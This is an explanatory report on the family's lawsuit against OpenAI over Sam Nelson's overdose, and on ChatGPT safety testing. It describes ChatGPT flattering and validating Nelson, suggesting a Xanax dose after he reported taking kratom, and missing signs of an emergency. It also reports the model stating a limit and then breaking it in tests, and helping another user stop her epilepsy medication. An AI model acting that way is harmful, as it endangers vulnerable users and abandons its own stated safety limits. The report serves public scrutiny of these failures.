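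The advice the family describes differs from harm reduction in three ways. It contained serious errors, the worst of which was suggesting an amount of Xanax to someone who had taken a large amount of kratom. It repeatedly included doses, although Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, a harm reduction educator, told DoubleBlind it was a misconception that people in the field can safely give dosing advice. And ChatGPT could not examine Nelson or check what he had taken.

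ChatGPT also encouraged Nelson. In the cough syrup conversation, it used the language of harm reduction to approve a larger dose. Harm reduction workers avoid judging people, but avoiding judgment doesn't mean praising a plan to take more of a drug. Joshua White, who founded a support line for people using psychedelics, said chatbots "endlessly validate" their users, and that this is sometimes dangerous.

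The family's most serious allegation is that ChatGPT did not respond to signs of danger. According to the complaint, it never recommended medical attention on Nelson's last night, despite his blurred vision and hiccups. Nausea after a large amount of kratom was already a reason to ask what else he had taken. A harm reduction worker would have urged him to call Poison Control or, if he became very drowsy or had trouble breathing, 911. His mother and stepfather were in the same house, and ChatGPT could have told him to wake them.

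## What did OpenAI reply, and does discontinuing the model answer the complaint?

OpenAI's main reply to the family is that Nelson's conversations took place on an old version of ChatGPT that nobody can use any more. The company did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it gave low usage as the reason, and developers can use other versions of the model until January 14, 2027. Removing GPT-4o reduces the risk to future users but doesn't settle whether OpenAI was responsible for the advice Nelson received. Tests in 2026 also found that ChatGPT still had some of the same weaknesses.

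### OpenAI's statements

SFGATE sent OpenAI detailed questions before publishing its story in January 2026. The company declined to answer them on the record, but Kayla Wood, a spokesperson, emailed a statement calling Nelson's death heartbreaking. She wrote that OpenAI's models "are designed to respond with care" when people ask sensitive questions, and that the company was still improving how they respond to signs of distress. She did not say that GPT-4o had been discontinued, and paying subscribers could still choose it at the time.

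Another press account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, adds that OpenAI said it bars ChatGPT from giving detailed advice on illegal drugs. This may be a loose paraphrase of SFGATE's own description of the company's rules, because the OpenAI statement SFGATE quotes includes no such sentence. If OpenAI did say it, the company was in effect admitting that the answers in Nelson's logs broke its rules.

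When the family sued in May, OpenAI said in an email quoted by Bloomberg Law that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". According to CBS News, OpenAI also said it had since updated that version. The company added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care, and that today's safeguards are meant to identify distress and guide people to real-world help. IBTimes UK names the spokesperson as Drew Pusateri.

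In these statements, OpenAI accepted that the conversations happened but did not say whether the advice was wrong, whether it contributed to Nelson's death or why the version is no longer available. It also did not blame Nelson, although it had argued in an earlier suicide case that the user broke its terms.

The phrase "version of ChatGPT" is also vague. It could mean GPT-4o, one of its many updates, or the whole product as it was in May 2025, including its memory feature and OpenAI's rules. IBTimes UK took it to mean the model. Replacing a model does not necessarily change the other parts of the product, some of which the family also blames.

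NDTV's summary of the September testimony includes no reply from OpenAI. A week earlier, the company had itself asked Congress for national rules on AI safety.

### When and why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two months after Nelson died. Users objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for pleasing people, and that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

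OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4o in stages:

- February 13, 2026: The company removed it from ChatGPT for most users.
- February 16, 2026: Developers were due to lose a chat-only version called chatgpt-4o-latest, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.
- April 3, 2026: Business and education customers lost it in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives this as the date when the model left every ChatGPT plan.
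- January 14, 2027: OpenAI plans to shut down two remaining versions in its API, the service that lets developers build its models into their own software.

OpenAI (2026) explained the February withdrawal in a notice on January 29. The company wrote that newer models now had the qualities people liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still have been up to about 800,000 people, since OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million around that time.

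OpenAI did not mention safety, Nelson or any lawsuit in the notice. The closest it came to giving a safety reason was a general line at the top of its page for developers, where it writes that it retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. Safety may still have played a part, since a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to describe a withdrawal as a safety measure. But the schedule does not suggest urgency, since business customers kept the model for seven more weeks and developers will have had it for eleven more months.

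OpenAI announced the API shutdown on October 14, 2026, four weeks after Turner-Scott's testimony was in the news. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period, and GPT-4.1 got the same notice, so the short notice is weak evidence of a concern about GPT-4o in particular.

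OpenAI's statement in May was accurate about ChatGPT, and probably about the version Nelson used on his last night. The two versions developers can still use date from August and November 2024. They may be closer to what he was using in December 2024, when ChatGPT gave the first detailed drug answer in the published accounts. A developer's product would not work just like ChatGPT, because developers write their own instructions for the model and decide what it remembers about a user. But when Turner-Scott spoke to Congress, a company could still have built a health chatbot on GPT-4o.

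OpenAI also moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models when it retired GPT-4o, so a user could resume a long chat about drugs. The new model would then base its replies partly on the old model's permissive answers. OpenAI could test whether the new model would follow those answers or correct them, but it doesn't mention such a test in any of its statements on the case.

### Which new safeguards would cover a 19-year-old?

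Many of the safeguards that OpenAI has announced since Nelson's death are for minors. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account, limit its hours of use and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In January 2026 it began using software to estimate which users are under 18. On August 18, 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a safety assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes the product as a set of settings, prompts and filters that ChatGPT turns on for users it estimates to be 13 to 17.

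None of this would have applied to Nelson's drug conversations, since he was an adult by then. Even if parental alerts had existed in 2023, when he was 17, they might not have helped. OpenAI has said the alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and drug use is not on that list.

Adults get only the general safeguards, such as training the model to recognize distress. The one most relevant to Nelson is an update for risk that builds up over time, which OpenAI announced two days after his family sued. But a system that checks mainly for despair or intent to self-harm could still miss someone who, like him, asks how to stay safe.

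OpenAI has also been working to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions for adults. In the January notice, it promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" and described plans for an adult version based on "treating adults like adults", within appropriate safeguards. This makes sense for many users. But in their complaint, the family blames similar instructions against preaching for how ChatGPT spoke to Nelson, who was legally an adult. To protect someone like him, OpenAI would have to keep a firm limit on suggesting doses while it loosens other limits.

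### How much have newer models improved?

OpenAI can fairly argue that it removed the model with the worst record and replaced it with better ones. GPT-4o's tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear probably explains many of the worst replies Nelson received. If newer models do this less and answer medical questions more accurately, a person asking Nelson's questions today should be safer.

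The company's measurements support this. GPT-4o scored 32% on realistic health conversations, while SFGATE reports that a newer model scored just under 70% in August 2025. That October, OpenAI published a comparison in which clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Neither test was mainly about recreational drugs, and in the second, the updated GPT-5 still gave roughly half as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o.

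Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT more recently and independently. Its staff ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17, 2026, before the teen launch, and the rest between August 25 and September 28. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis referral. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

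| Share of replies that: | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

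Replies about substance use went against the trend, with ChatGPT naming a hotline in 4% of them before the launch and 58% after it. This is the result closest to Nelson's situation, and it favors OpenAI. The testers also found that ChatGPT generally did not help users harm themselves. Common Sense Media checks for five severe harms, including help with dangerous substances. ChatGPT fell short of the group's 95% standard for detecting a crisis on three of them, but not on dangerous substances.

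But ChatGPT still did not name a hotline in about four in ten replies about substance use. In one exchange, it correctly refused to help a teenager get pills for finals week but did not suggest talking to an adult or a doctor. The number of prompts varied by topic, so the percentages for a single topic may be based on few replies.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the teen settings alone. That matters less for judging OpenAI's reply to the family, which depends on whether ChatGPT as a whole has become safer. A bigger limitation is that the results come from teenagers' accounts, so they don't show how ChatGPT would answer an adult who had been discussing drugs with it for months.

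#### Weaknesses that resemble Nelson's conversations

Before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts included a question, often a safety check such as whether the user was having trouble breathing. Afterward, only 13% did. Craig Smolin, the toxicologist who reviewed Nelson's chats for SFGATE, said that AI systems leave out the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. On Nelson's last night, the obvious question was whether he had been drinking. The testers' finding suggests that ChatGPT had become less likely to include such a question in a reply to a teenager, even as it got better at naming hotlines for drug problems.

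ChatGPT also sometimes stated a limit and then ignored it. It told one tester that it would not role-play someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. It told another to see a pediatrician about early puberty, then offered to assess the question itself. Nelson's final conversation followed the same pattern, but the advice was more dangerous. ChatGPT gave him a sound warning, then suggested Xanax after he had taken kratom, which the warning should have ruled out.

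In another test, a user described symptoms of psychosis, including three days without sleep, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the details from its memory, but also recommended speaking to an adult. In May 2025, it had similarly complied when Nelson asked not to hear about the dangers of the drugs he had taken.

#### Accounts for 19-year-olds

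Common Sense Media also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, Nelson's age when he died. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers used these accounts to send about 1,000 prompts, talking about middle school and locker combinations. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its replies.

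The test checked whether the age-estimation software catches children who register as adults, and the software did not catch them. The result makes no difference for real 19-year-olds, because even software that worked perfectly would leave them with the adult version.

#### Parental alerts

Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after the parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. Common Sense Media received four alerts in its much longer tests, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

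The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. Its senior director of AI programs, Robbie Torney, told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that on the promises parents would care about most, the teen version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous one. Chakarian notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI also released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

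The new rating is worse than the "moderate risk" Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT in 2025, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The group has since added harder tests and cautions against using its ratings to measure change in the product, so the worse rating does not mean ChatGPT had become more dangerous.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly helped her stop taking her medication. She had moved to the United States from a village in China and was lonely and out of work. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, found that she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, over four times Nelson's rate in the period before his death.

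Wan took lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures by calming overactive nerve cells. According to the newspaper's summary, ChatGPT helped her lower the dose toward zero and reassured her when warning signs appeared, and doctors considered the plan dangerous because it could cause seizures. People with epilepsy normally stop a drug under a doctor's supervision, because seizures can return as its level in the body falls.

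The cause of her death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause, such as an injury or drowning. It often follows a seizure, which can disrupt breathing and the heartbeat. Frequent convulsive seizures raise the risk, so stopping an effective drug could plausibly have contributed. But SUDEP also kills people who take their medication as prescribed, which makes it harder to prove what caused a particular death.

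Wan's parents have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They say ChatGPT told her not to worry, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* (2026). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that no court has tested the claim that reducing her epilepsy medication contributed to her death.

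Wan's case complicates OpenAI's argument about old versions. The newspaper report begins with a phone call in early February, when Wan suddenly went silent while talking to her father. If she died around then, GPT-4o was still available to paying subscribers. OpenAI could say, as it did about Nelson, that a model it has since removed gave her the advice. But that would draw attention to its decision to bring GPT-4o back after withdrawing it the previous August. If she was using a newer model, retiring GPT-4o would not have protected her.

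The two cases also call for different safeguards. A filter for recreational drugs might have caught many of Nelson's questions, but Wan was asking about a prescription medicine, and the danger came from taking less of it. A model would have needed to treat changing the dose as a medical decision and send her back to her doctor.

### Could the same thing happen again?

The withdrawal comes too late for Nelson's family. A carmaker that stops selling a faulty model makes the roads safer, but it is still accountable to the people the fault has already injured.

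Turner-Scott's argument is also about how OpenAI makes decisions. She told CBS News that a chatbot can end a conversation if its makers program it to, and that OpenAI "took away the programming that did that". She believes the company chose to do this, which the published chats do not prove. But they do show that ChatGPT refused her son's questions in 2023 and answered similar ones a year later, after OpenAI had changed the product. Replacing GPT-4o with another model therefore isn't reassuring by itself, because GPT-4o was also introduced as a new model.

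Common Sense Media found a smaller example. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for Teens as having stronger protections, but after the launch ChatGPT named hotlines less often in reply to the crisis prompts and asked far fewer questions. Other safety behavior improved, but parents had no way of knowing what had improved and what had got worse.

The family believes that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out. According to PPC Land, the company launched it one day before Google's scheduled announcement about its rival model, Gemini. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that competition to release models quickly has kept the company from testing them comprehensively. OpenAI's statements on the case describe safeguards and work with clinicians, but no change in how it decides a model is ready for release.

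Common Sense Media credits OpenAI with publishing detailed rules for how ChatGPT should treat minors and committing to include tests for under-18s in its safety reports on new models. But the group found no published safety data for the individual teen features, and it asked OpenAI to give independent researchers access to products before and after release. Engadget quotes a stronger demand from the family's side that OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026, until scientific testing and independent oversight show that it is safe.

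Outside testing would also help settle what went wrong in Nelson's case. OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so researchers cannot test his questions on the product he used, and after January 14 most will also lose access to the remaining developer versions. If OpenAI has kept copies, it could publish how often the old model and a current one suggest a dose in his conversations. That comparison would be much better evidence for its reply than the old version's removal.

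OpenAI has said that voluntary measures are not enough. On September 10, 2026, it asked Congress for national rules requiring standard testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). That supports the family's point that federal law did not require these things. But OpenAI asked for rules based on a model's capabilities, and GPT-4o needed no unusual capability to suggest a dose of a common sedative. Such rules would help someone like Nelson only if the required tests covered ordinary medical and drug advice.

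## What does the family's lawsuit claim, and where does it stand?

Turner-Scott and Scott claim that GPT-4o was a defective product, that OpenAI released it carelessly, and that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. They filed the suit on May 12, 2026, which is the last confirmed step in the case. No answer from OpenAI, ruling, trial date or settlement is known. The family will probably find it hardest to prove that Nelson would have lived without ChatGPT's advice.

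### The parties and what the family wants

Tech Justice Law brought the case with the Seattle firm Social Media Victims Law Center and a Yale Law School project whose students work with outside groups. Tech Justice Law and the Seattle firm had already sued Character.AI together in 2024. In a brief published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they call that suit the first US wrongful death case against an AI company.

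PPC Land lists five defendants: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and four entities, OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI created OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, almost five months after Nelson died, and the family argues that it is liable for what the older companies did. Tech Justice Law's own list of cases omits OpCo. Its lawyers may regard OpCo as OpenAI Group's former name, as they do in a complaint for another client, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

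The family wants compensation and punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. They also want the court to order OpenAI to program ChatGPT to refuse questions about illegal drugs, end conversations automatically during a medical crisis, and give comprehensive safety warnings.

As written, these orders might not have protected Nelson. US shops sell kratom openly and Xanax is legal with a prescription, so a rule about illegal drugs might not cover the advice he received on his last night. Ending a conversation during a crisis could also leave someone without instructions, unless ChatGPT first told them to call for help.

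OpenAI will probably resist the family's demand to pause ChatGPT Health by arguing that Nelson never used that product. According to PPC Land, the complaint relies on a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's system 60 medical cases written by clinicians and collected 960 replies. The system missed high-risk emergencies in more than half of the acute cases, and the ones it underrated included respiratory failure. The test is better evidence about the current danger than Nelson's chats are, but a judge would have to decide whether a suit over GPT-4o can cover a later product.

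### The nine claims

The complaint has nine causes of action, or legal grounds for suing. Seven of them also appear in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). The other two are the claim about practicing medicine and the one against Altman personally.

| Claim | What the family must prove, in outline |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | GPT-4o had a defective design that contributed to the death, however careful OpenAI was |
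| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew about or that experts could have known about |
| Negligent design | OpenAI took less care over the design than a reasonable company would |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonable company would have given a warning that OpenAI did not give |
| Negligence through unauthorized practice of medicine | ChatGPT's advice broke licensing rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm |
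| Violation of the Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI did business in an unlawful, unfair or deceptive way, and this cost the plaintiffs money or property |
| Negligent undertaking (Altman only) | Altman took on responsibility for safety and handled it carelessly |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' fault caused the death, and his relatives suffered losses |
| Survival action | Nelson would have had a claim of his own if he had lived |

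Of the last two claims in the table, wrongful death covers what the relatives lost, such as Nelson's companionship, while the survival action is Nelson's own claim, pursued after his death. In California, only the survival action can bring punitive damages. To get them, the family would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and would have to connect it to someone senior at the company. Altman's decisions therefore matter to the case against OpenAI as well as to the case against him.

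Scott, as Nelson's stepfather, may face a separate objection to his right to sue. When someone dies without a spouse or children, California lets the parents sue for wrongful death, but not normally a stepfather who has not adopted the child. Losing him as a plaintiff would not end Turner-Scott's claim.

### Was GPT-4o defective?

California law lets plaintiffs prove a design defect in two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or they can show that the design contributed to the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second test helps the family because OpenAI has the internal records and would have to justify its choices.

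Jurors could easily apply the test of ordinary expectations to a chatbot that warns about a drug mixture and then suggests a dose. But California courts reserve that test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that a language model's design is too technical to judge that way.

According to PPC Land, the complaint identifies five defects in GPT-4o, including its memory, its tendency to please and its limited view of earlier messages. Those three could have weakened its warnings. The complaint also criticizes the model's human-like manner. ChatGPT told Nelson "You're never alone" on September 3, 2024, and the family argues that such language made it harder for him to question its advice.

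The remaining alleged defect is that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations. The family's graphs of Nelson's messages are weak evidence for this, because they show that his use of ChatGPT increased, but not why. Internal documents about how OpenAI measured success would be more useful.

Under the risk-benefit test, a jury considers whether a safer design was practical. ChatGPT's refusal of April 9, 2024 is good evidence that it was, since OpenAI already had a product that declined such questions. OpenAI could answer that refusing all of them would deprive people of useful warnings. The family would do better to propose a narrower rule, such as never suggesting a sedative dose to someone who has just reported taking another depressant.

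#### Failure to warn

In the warning claims, the family says OpenAI should have warned users that ChatGPT might recommend something dangerous. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT told Nelson the mixture was risky, although Futurism's *Not a Doctor* calls its warnings "tepid". That doesn't fully answer the family, because those warnings were about the danger of mixing drugs, not the danger of relying on ChatGPT.

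OpenAI displays a short notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. A jury might find this warning enough for someone writing a history essay but not for someone about to take a sedative. Tech Justice Law says OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT to decide how urgent their medical problems were. If the family can prove this, a general notice will look less adequate.

### Negligence and Altman's decisions

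The negligence claim concerns OpenAI's conduct. The complaint alleges that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. PPC Land quotes an employee as saying of the testing, "We basically failed at the process." Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling highly capable AI, left days later and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

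This evidence suggests haste, but it is not specifically about medical advice. OpenAI's preparedness team, which admitted that the schedule was "squeezed", tests mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The family would still need to show that a longer test would probably have found the problem with drug doses.

OpenAI also had more than a year between the launch and Nelson's death to find and fix the problem. This could be a stronger argument for the family than the hurried week, especially if internal records show that staff saw similar conversations and did nothing.

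To hold Altman personally liable, the family must show that he took on safety work that users depended on, did it carelessly, and thereby increased the danger or led people to rely on him. Running the company does not by itself make him liable. If he overruled his own safety staff, that would be direct personal involvement. In Florida's lawsuit, the state's Attorney General similarly alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

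### Did ChatGPT practice medicine?

California makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for someone's condition without a medical license. A family can use the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence if the violation caused the injury and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect people like the victim.

The complaint calls ChatGPT an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. The strongest supporting fact is that ChatGPT, unlike a general article about Xanax, took account of Nelson's weight, tolerance and symptoms, and recommended an amount of a prescription drug for his nausea.

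OpenAI could reply that the licensing law applies to people, and that ChatGPT never claimed to be a doctor. People can also legally tell a friend what to take for an upset stomach. If a judge accepts the family's theory, the next question will be when giving health information becomes treatment. The answer would affect every chatbot that answers health questions.

The complaint also cites a newer California law that bars AI systems from using words that imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, seven months after Nelson died, so OpenAI could not have broken it in his conversations. It may still support the family's request for changes to ChatGPT.

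### Did the advice cause his death?

The family alleges in its complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, that "Sam died by taking the medical advice ChatGPT was programmed to provide." Under California law, the family must persuade a jury that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

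For the last conversation, this means showing that Nelson took Xanax because of ChatGPT's reply, and that without the Xanax he would have lived.

#### The alcohol and the kratom

OpenAI could call an expert to testify that the alcohol and kratom would have killed Nelson without the Xanax. If the jury agreed, the dose advice would not be a legal cause of his death. The family's expert would need to use the levels in his blood to explain why he probably would have survived without the Xanax. The possibility that he took 7-OH makes this harder, because it is stronger than kratom and so more likely to have been fatal without the Xanax.

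But if each substance contributed to Nelson's death, the alcohol doesn't excuse OpenAI. Under California law, more than one factor can be a substantial cause of a harm, and a company can't avoid responsibility by pointing to another factor.

OpenAI will probably stress that ChatGPT advised Xanax only if Nelson had taken no other depressants, and that he had been drinking. The family can answer that the kratom he had reported already ruled out Xanax under that condition. The complete log should show whether he had mentioned alcohol to ChatGPT that night.

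#### His own decision

A jury could conclude that Nelson would have taken Xanax whatever ChatGPT wrote, because he raised the subject himself, evidently had some, and appears to have taken it with kratom two weeks earlier. But he asked ChatGPT first, and he trusted it and had spent months checking his plans with it. Jurors may infer from this that the answer mattered to him, even though nobody saw him take the pill.

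The timing could decide this point. If he took the Xanax before he asked, the suggested dose cannot have caused him to take it. Toxicologists could also compare the amount in his blood with the amount ChatGPT suggested. A close match would support the family's claim, while a much higher level would suggest he was not following the advice.

The family's claim goes beyond the last night. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Nelson's drug use for months, and the conversation of May 17 had already linked Xanax with relief from kratom nausea. If he got the idea there, the fact that he named the drug himself helps OpenAI less. But a claim covering months also brings in more possible causes of his death, among them his anxiety, his friends and whoever supplied the drugs.

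On the design defect claim, a jury would ask what Nelson would have done if ChatGPT had refused to suggest a dose. On the failure-to-warn claim, it would ask whether a better warning would have changed his mind. California courts have not generally presumed that people obey warnings.

Nelson's messages are mixed evidence on whether a clear answer could have stopped him. He often asked whether he would be okay, which suggests that it could have. But after the warning in February 2025 he kept asking, and on May 17 he dismissed the dangers.

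#### The missed emergency

The family also faults ChatGPT for not telling Nelson to get medical help. This claim could succeed even if he took the Xanax before asking. The family would have to show that he would have followed the advice, or woken his parents, and that treatment would probably have saved him. California courts generally do not award damages for losing a chance of survival that was 50% or less.

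#### Dividing the fault

In California, a family can still recover damages when an adult's own bad decision contributed to his death. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge reduces the damages to match, even in strict liability cases. If the jury valued the family's losses at $1 million and put 70% of the fault on Nelson, the family would receive at most $300,000. For losses such as companionship and moral support, each defendant pays only its own share, so OpenAI could also try to reduce its share by blaming whoever sold Nelson the drugs.

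OpenAI could go further and argue that Nelson's decision broke the chain of causation. That argument works best when a person does something the defendant could not have foreseen. It would be difficult to make here, because it is foreseeable that someone who receives a dose recommendation will follow it. Nelson's death also appears to have been an accident, so OpenAI would find it harder than in the suicide cases to argue that the user intended the harm.

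### What defenses could OpenAI use?

OpenAI has made statements to reporters but is not known to have pleaded any defense to this suit in court. Its filings in other cases indicate what it may argue.

#### Its terms of use

In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. It could make the same argument about Nelson's questions on illegal drug use. Misuse is a good defense when a maker could not have expected it, but OpenAI had written rules for questions about drugs because it knew that people asked them. A company also cannot normally use its terms to escape strict liability when a defective product injures someone.

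OpenAI's terms also require arbitration, a private process without a jury, for many disputes. The company could try to move the survival action there, because that claim was originally Nelson's. Turner-Scott's wrongful death claim is her own, and California courts have generally allowed relatives to keep such claims in court. Nelson was 17 when he first used ChatGPT, and minors can cancel many contracts, but his age then is a weak reason to ignore the terms because he kept using it for well over a year as an adult.

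#### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict liability covers products, and courts have long hesitated to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court in California held that the information in the book was not a product. OpenAI could argue that wrong advice from a chatbot is not a product either.

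But the same court accepted that navigation charts could be products, because people use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might be one too. The family can also point out that a book gives every reader the same text, while ChatGPT recommended a dose to Nelson based on what he had told it. Their focus on memory, flattery and missing refusals is therefore useful, because these are features of a machine that OpenAI could change without banning any idea.

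Two rulings on newer technology differ. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge dismissed product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim continue. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia treat Character.AI as a product for her claims about the app's design. Neither ruling binds the judge in the Nelson case. If the family loses on this issue, its negligence claims could still go ahead.

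#### The First Amendment

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies are speech, or that users have a constitutional right to receive them. It appears to have used this defense in a lawsuit brought by a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from her suit.

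Free speech protects much dangerous information, including books about drugs, but it has not protected every harmful use of words. In 1975, California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led teenagers to race to a location and force another driver off the road. In Garcia's case, the judge said she was not ready at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Garcia's suit settled, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

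The distinction between ideas and design also matters in Nelson's case. Banning ChatGPT from discussing drugs would raise a more serious free speech problem than awarding damages because it recommended a dose to one sick person.

#### Section 230

Section 230 is the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes its key phrase, "information provided by another information content provider". OpenAI invoked the law in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

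The obvious reply is that OpenAI's model wrote the advice Nelson received, not another user, and a company that helps create content, even in part, loses the protection for that content. OpenAI could argue that the model only rearranges what other people have written, or that Nelson's prompts shaped the result, but neither argument fits well with a dose recommendation that appeared in no source and that he hadn't asked for. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for this technology.

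Whether Section 230 protects ChatGPT is not settled law. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots, but the ruling in Garcia's case was not based on Section 230, and a California appeals court has yet to decide the issue.

#### Knowledge, autonomy and the old version

OpenAI told a federal court in September 2026 that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker against Turner-Scott because her son was the user, he described his condition in the chat, and OpenAI would have needed to warn only him.

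Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (PPC Land prints the number as 1741.46) has also barred AI developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI may dispute whether the section applies to a death in 2025. Even if it applies, the company can still contest causation and argue that others were at fault.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o could become evidence against the company. Courts usually exclude later safety improvements as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them, but California allows such evidence in strict liability cases. The family could try to use the removal to show that a safer design was possible, although OpenAI could answer that it retired the model because few people used it.

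### Where the case stands

In May 2026, Tech Justice Law listed the suit as active, with the May 12 filing as the latest update. The court may have recorded later steps that nobody has reported. It is unclear whether the suit has joined a larger group of cases called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

Judge Stephen Murphy created that group on February 3, 2026, when he ordered the coordination of twelve suits from courts across California, including the Raines'. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared questions, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did a bank suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after talking to ChatGPT.

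The Nelson suit was filed three months later, so it was not on the judge's list, but later cases can be added. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that "many" of the dozen earlier suits by Tech Justice Law and its partners have joined. They count Turner-Scott's suit among the dozen but do not say whether it has joined. It would be an obvious candidate, since the group's lawyers argue that their cases concern the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT.

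Joining the other cases could explain why OpenAI has filed no known answer. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the papers to answer or file a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. But Murphy paused the twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took charge.

Coordination would let the family share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's internal records. It could also slow the case, and rulings in suits about suicide or delusions might not settle the most important issues in Nelson's, such as the licensing claim and the effect of the alcohol.

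### Other suits against OpenAI

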